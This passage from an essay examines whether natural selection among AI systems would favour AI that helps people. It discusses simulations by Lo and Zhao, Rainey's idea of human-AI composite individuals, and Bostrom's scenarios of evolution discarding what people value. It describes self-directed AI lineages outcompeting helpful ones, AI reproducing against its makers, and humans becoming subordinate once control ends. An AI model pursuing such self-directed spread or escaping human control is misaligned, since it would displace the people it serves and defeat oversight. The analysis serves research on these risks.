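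The effects of control can fade after it ends. Suppose people then help all systems equally, failures are rare, and a lineage that always helps has 5 per cent lower fitness per cycle than a self-directed rival. Its size relative to the rival falls to about 8 per cent of the starting value in 50 cycles, which could fit into one human generation. The change may be hard to see at first if the rival starts out rare. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which people still restored helpful systems preferentially. In every case, the helpful share averaged at least 87 per cent over the first human generation after control ended, although in one it was heading for 20 per cent.

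### Whether some help is enough

Selection may favour some help but not enough to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity makes the human population grow faster, that self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly, and that both effects increase as the ratio of AI to people rises. If their combined effect can grow without limit and the two kinds of activity are equally powerful, more than half of AI activity must be helpful for people to survive. The 28 per cent in the example would be enough only if a unit of helpful activity did about 2.6 times as much good as a unit of self-directed activity did harm.

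The harm to people is an assumption rather than a result. An AI system that spent all its income on more servers might take land and electricity that people needed, or it might do them little harm. If the total harm stayed small enough, the human population could keep growing without help.

Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values for the unknown quantities to see how often selection would produce enough help. With no rewards in normal cycles and no self-repair, selection favoured some help in 7.9 per cent of combinations and enough help in only 2.4 per cent. A reward of 20 per cent raised the share with enough help to 36.4 per cent. When they chose much more favourable ranges for failures, costs, accuracy and the help people needed, that share rose to 99.7 per cent. These results suggest that regular rewards would be a more dependable incentive than repairs after rare failures,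 but the percentages are not probabilities of human survival, because nobody knows which values are realistic.

Butler's idea has its best support when AI depends completely on people. Suppose AI can't repair itself, and people's ability to restore it shrinks with their numbers. As the human population declines, each failure destroys more of the AI population, which reduces the harm AI does and lets people recover. Predators can face a similar limit when they have eaten most of their prey. In the model, the AI population can't drive human numbers steadily to zero, even if it helps too little for people to prosper. But this result doesn't rule out a sudden catastrophe, or a decline to so few people that an accident kills the rest.

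If AI can repair itself and grow quickly without people, the outcome may depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran two simulations from the same starting point. In one, five failures in the first human generation slowed the AI population's growth, and human numbers rose until selection favoured enough help to sustain them. In the other, only one failure occurred in that generation, so AI grew faster and the human population began to shrink. As people became less able to restore machines, AI had less incentive to help them. People reached the safer path within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 such runs.

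These results support part of Butler's conjecture and qualify the rest. AI systems' dependence on people can protect people from complete replacement, but it favours kindness only if people reward or restore the systems that are kind. Better self-repair weakens both effects, and customers would pay for it.

### Humans as part of a composite individual

Butler took a different view in his 1865 essay "Lucubratio Ebria", where he described machines as extra limbs and wrote that it was a mistake to treat them as living things that would triumph over mankind. In his examples, a stick lengthens the arm, a notebook stores memories, and a railway train is a foot that 500 people can share. On this view, people and machines develop together, so it makes little sense to ask whether one will keep the other.

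Rainey and Hochberg (2025) gave this idea a modern form in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* According to Shi's *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (2026), they compared the growing interdependence of humans and AI with the origins of chromosomes, complex cells and many-celled organisms. In each transition, things that once reproduced separately became parts of a larger individual that reproduced as a whole.

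Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, considers how AI could enter such a union. A central AI that never reproduced might change which people had the most children, but this alone would not create a new individual, because the combination of humans and AI would have no offspring. AI lineages that reproduced on their own could become lasting partners of human families. Alternatively, each child could receive an AI derived from those of its parents, as Rainey proposed in 2023. Rainey thinks inherited AI is the clearest candidate for an "autogenic" transition, in which a lineage itself produces a new component, which its offspring then inherit.

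Children could inherit their family's AI through law or custom instead of through eggs or sperm. For selection to act on it, differences between families' systems would have to persist and affect how well the families did. Families already pass on devices, subscriptions and data, but a child's phone soon gets the same software updates as everyone else's. If updates erase the differences between families' AIs, selection has little to act on.

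Another difficulty is that AI develops much faster than humans reproduce. Lo and Zhao estimate that 25 to 120 cycles of AI development fit into one human generation. The AI part of a composite could therefore change many times before the composite reproduced, and might evolve to spread itself at the human part's expense. Rainey also expects partnerships with independently reproducing AI to need ways of controlling such conflicts.

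Companies might form composites with AI faster than families could. Companies vary and compete, but they don't usually produce new companies that resemble them. Rainey suggests this could change if a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions became part of a portable AI system. The owners could copy the system to a new site, where it would recruit and train staff. Competition would then favour the combinations of business and AI that founded the most businesses like themselves. People would keep their jobs in these companies partly by complying with the AI's decisions.

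Something that starts inside a lineage can become separate from it. Rainey gives the example of a facial cancer in Tasmanian devils, which began in an animal's own cells and now spreads between devils as its own lineage. Similarly, an AI could begin as a family's or company's tool and then reproduce in ways that harm its makers.

Even a successful union might leave people with little control. The ancestor of mitochondria helped to found a new kind of cell but lost most of its genes and came under the nucleus's control. Rainey warns that humans could become similarly essential but subordinate, and that having created the AI "would confer no protection". Selection on the composite would favour whichever arrangement left the most descendants, regardless of which part came first.

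People could thus have living descendants and pass on many of their traits without remaining independent. Even if they shared an evolutionary fate with an AI, they would not necessarily share a mind with it. Shi argues that a composite of the two would need a further kind of organisation to be a cognitive individual as well as an evolutionary one. Its human members might still have their own thoughts and wishes, and could be unhappy with their place in it.

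### What selection may discard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that evolution could eliminate what people value even if it continued to produce intelligent and complex things. In one of his scenarios, human minds that run as software might save money by replacing parts of themselves with standard modules, first for simple tasks and eventually for nearly everything. If efficient modules didn't need conscious experience, competition could produce a highly advanced society in which nobody was conscious.

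In another scenario, minds remain conscious but give up everything except work. Humour, love, art and play may have helped our ancestors to survive or find mates, but they might not help future minds to compete. Suppose one group devotes 10 per cent of its resources to them and a rival devotes none. If growth is proportional to the remaining resources, the first group falls to a tenth of the rival's size after about 22 generations. It may still exist, but it has much less influence.

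Bostrom thought coordination could prevent this. In his example, a 10 per cent tax on the group that only works would remove its advantage. But if one country refused to impose the tax, that group could grow fastest there and eventually outcompete the others. Bostrom therefore concluded that long-term control of evolution would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. This could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship.

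One objection is that selection may preserve some of what we value because some of it is useful. Curiosity helps scientists make discoveries, and friends often work well together. Conscious experience might also be inseparable from some kinds of intelligence, in which case minds without it could not fully replace us. Bostrom's scenarios describe what could happen if these links broke, but nobody knows whether they would.

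A world authority would also be dangerous, because it could become oppressive or enforce mistaken values for a very long time, with no rivals to show that another way of living was better. Something less than a world government might be enough, at least for a while. For example, if a few countries controlled the supply of advanced chips, they could agree on rules for copying AI systems. The agreement would have to last, because in Lo and Zhao's model the effects of control tend to disappear after it ends.

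Evolution has produced minds, love and morality, but this is weak evidence about what it will produce in the future, though some people trust it for this reason. The traits that spread under past conditions might fail under new ones, and anyone who can ask whether to trust evolution must live in a world where it produced minds. Evolution has also produced parasites and painful diseases, since a trait can raise fitness whether it makes lives better or worse.

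Even if selection favoured our survival, that wouldn't show that our survival was good. People who want humanity to continue need other reasons, such as the value of human lives or the wrong of killing or displacing people against their will. People who would welcome AI successors also need to show what would be good about them, since success in competition wouldn't. Butler kept these questions separate in his letter. He predicted that the machines would be free of jealousy and greed, and that people would probably be better off under their rule, but he still called for the immediate destruction of every machine.
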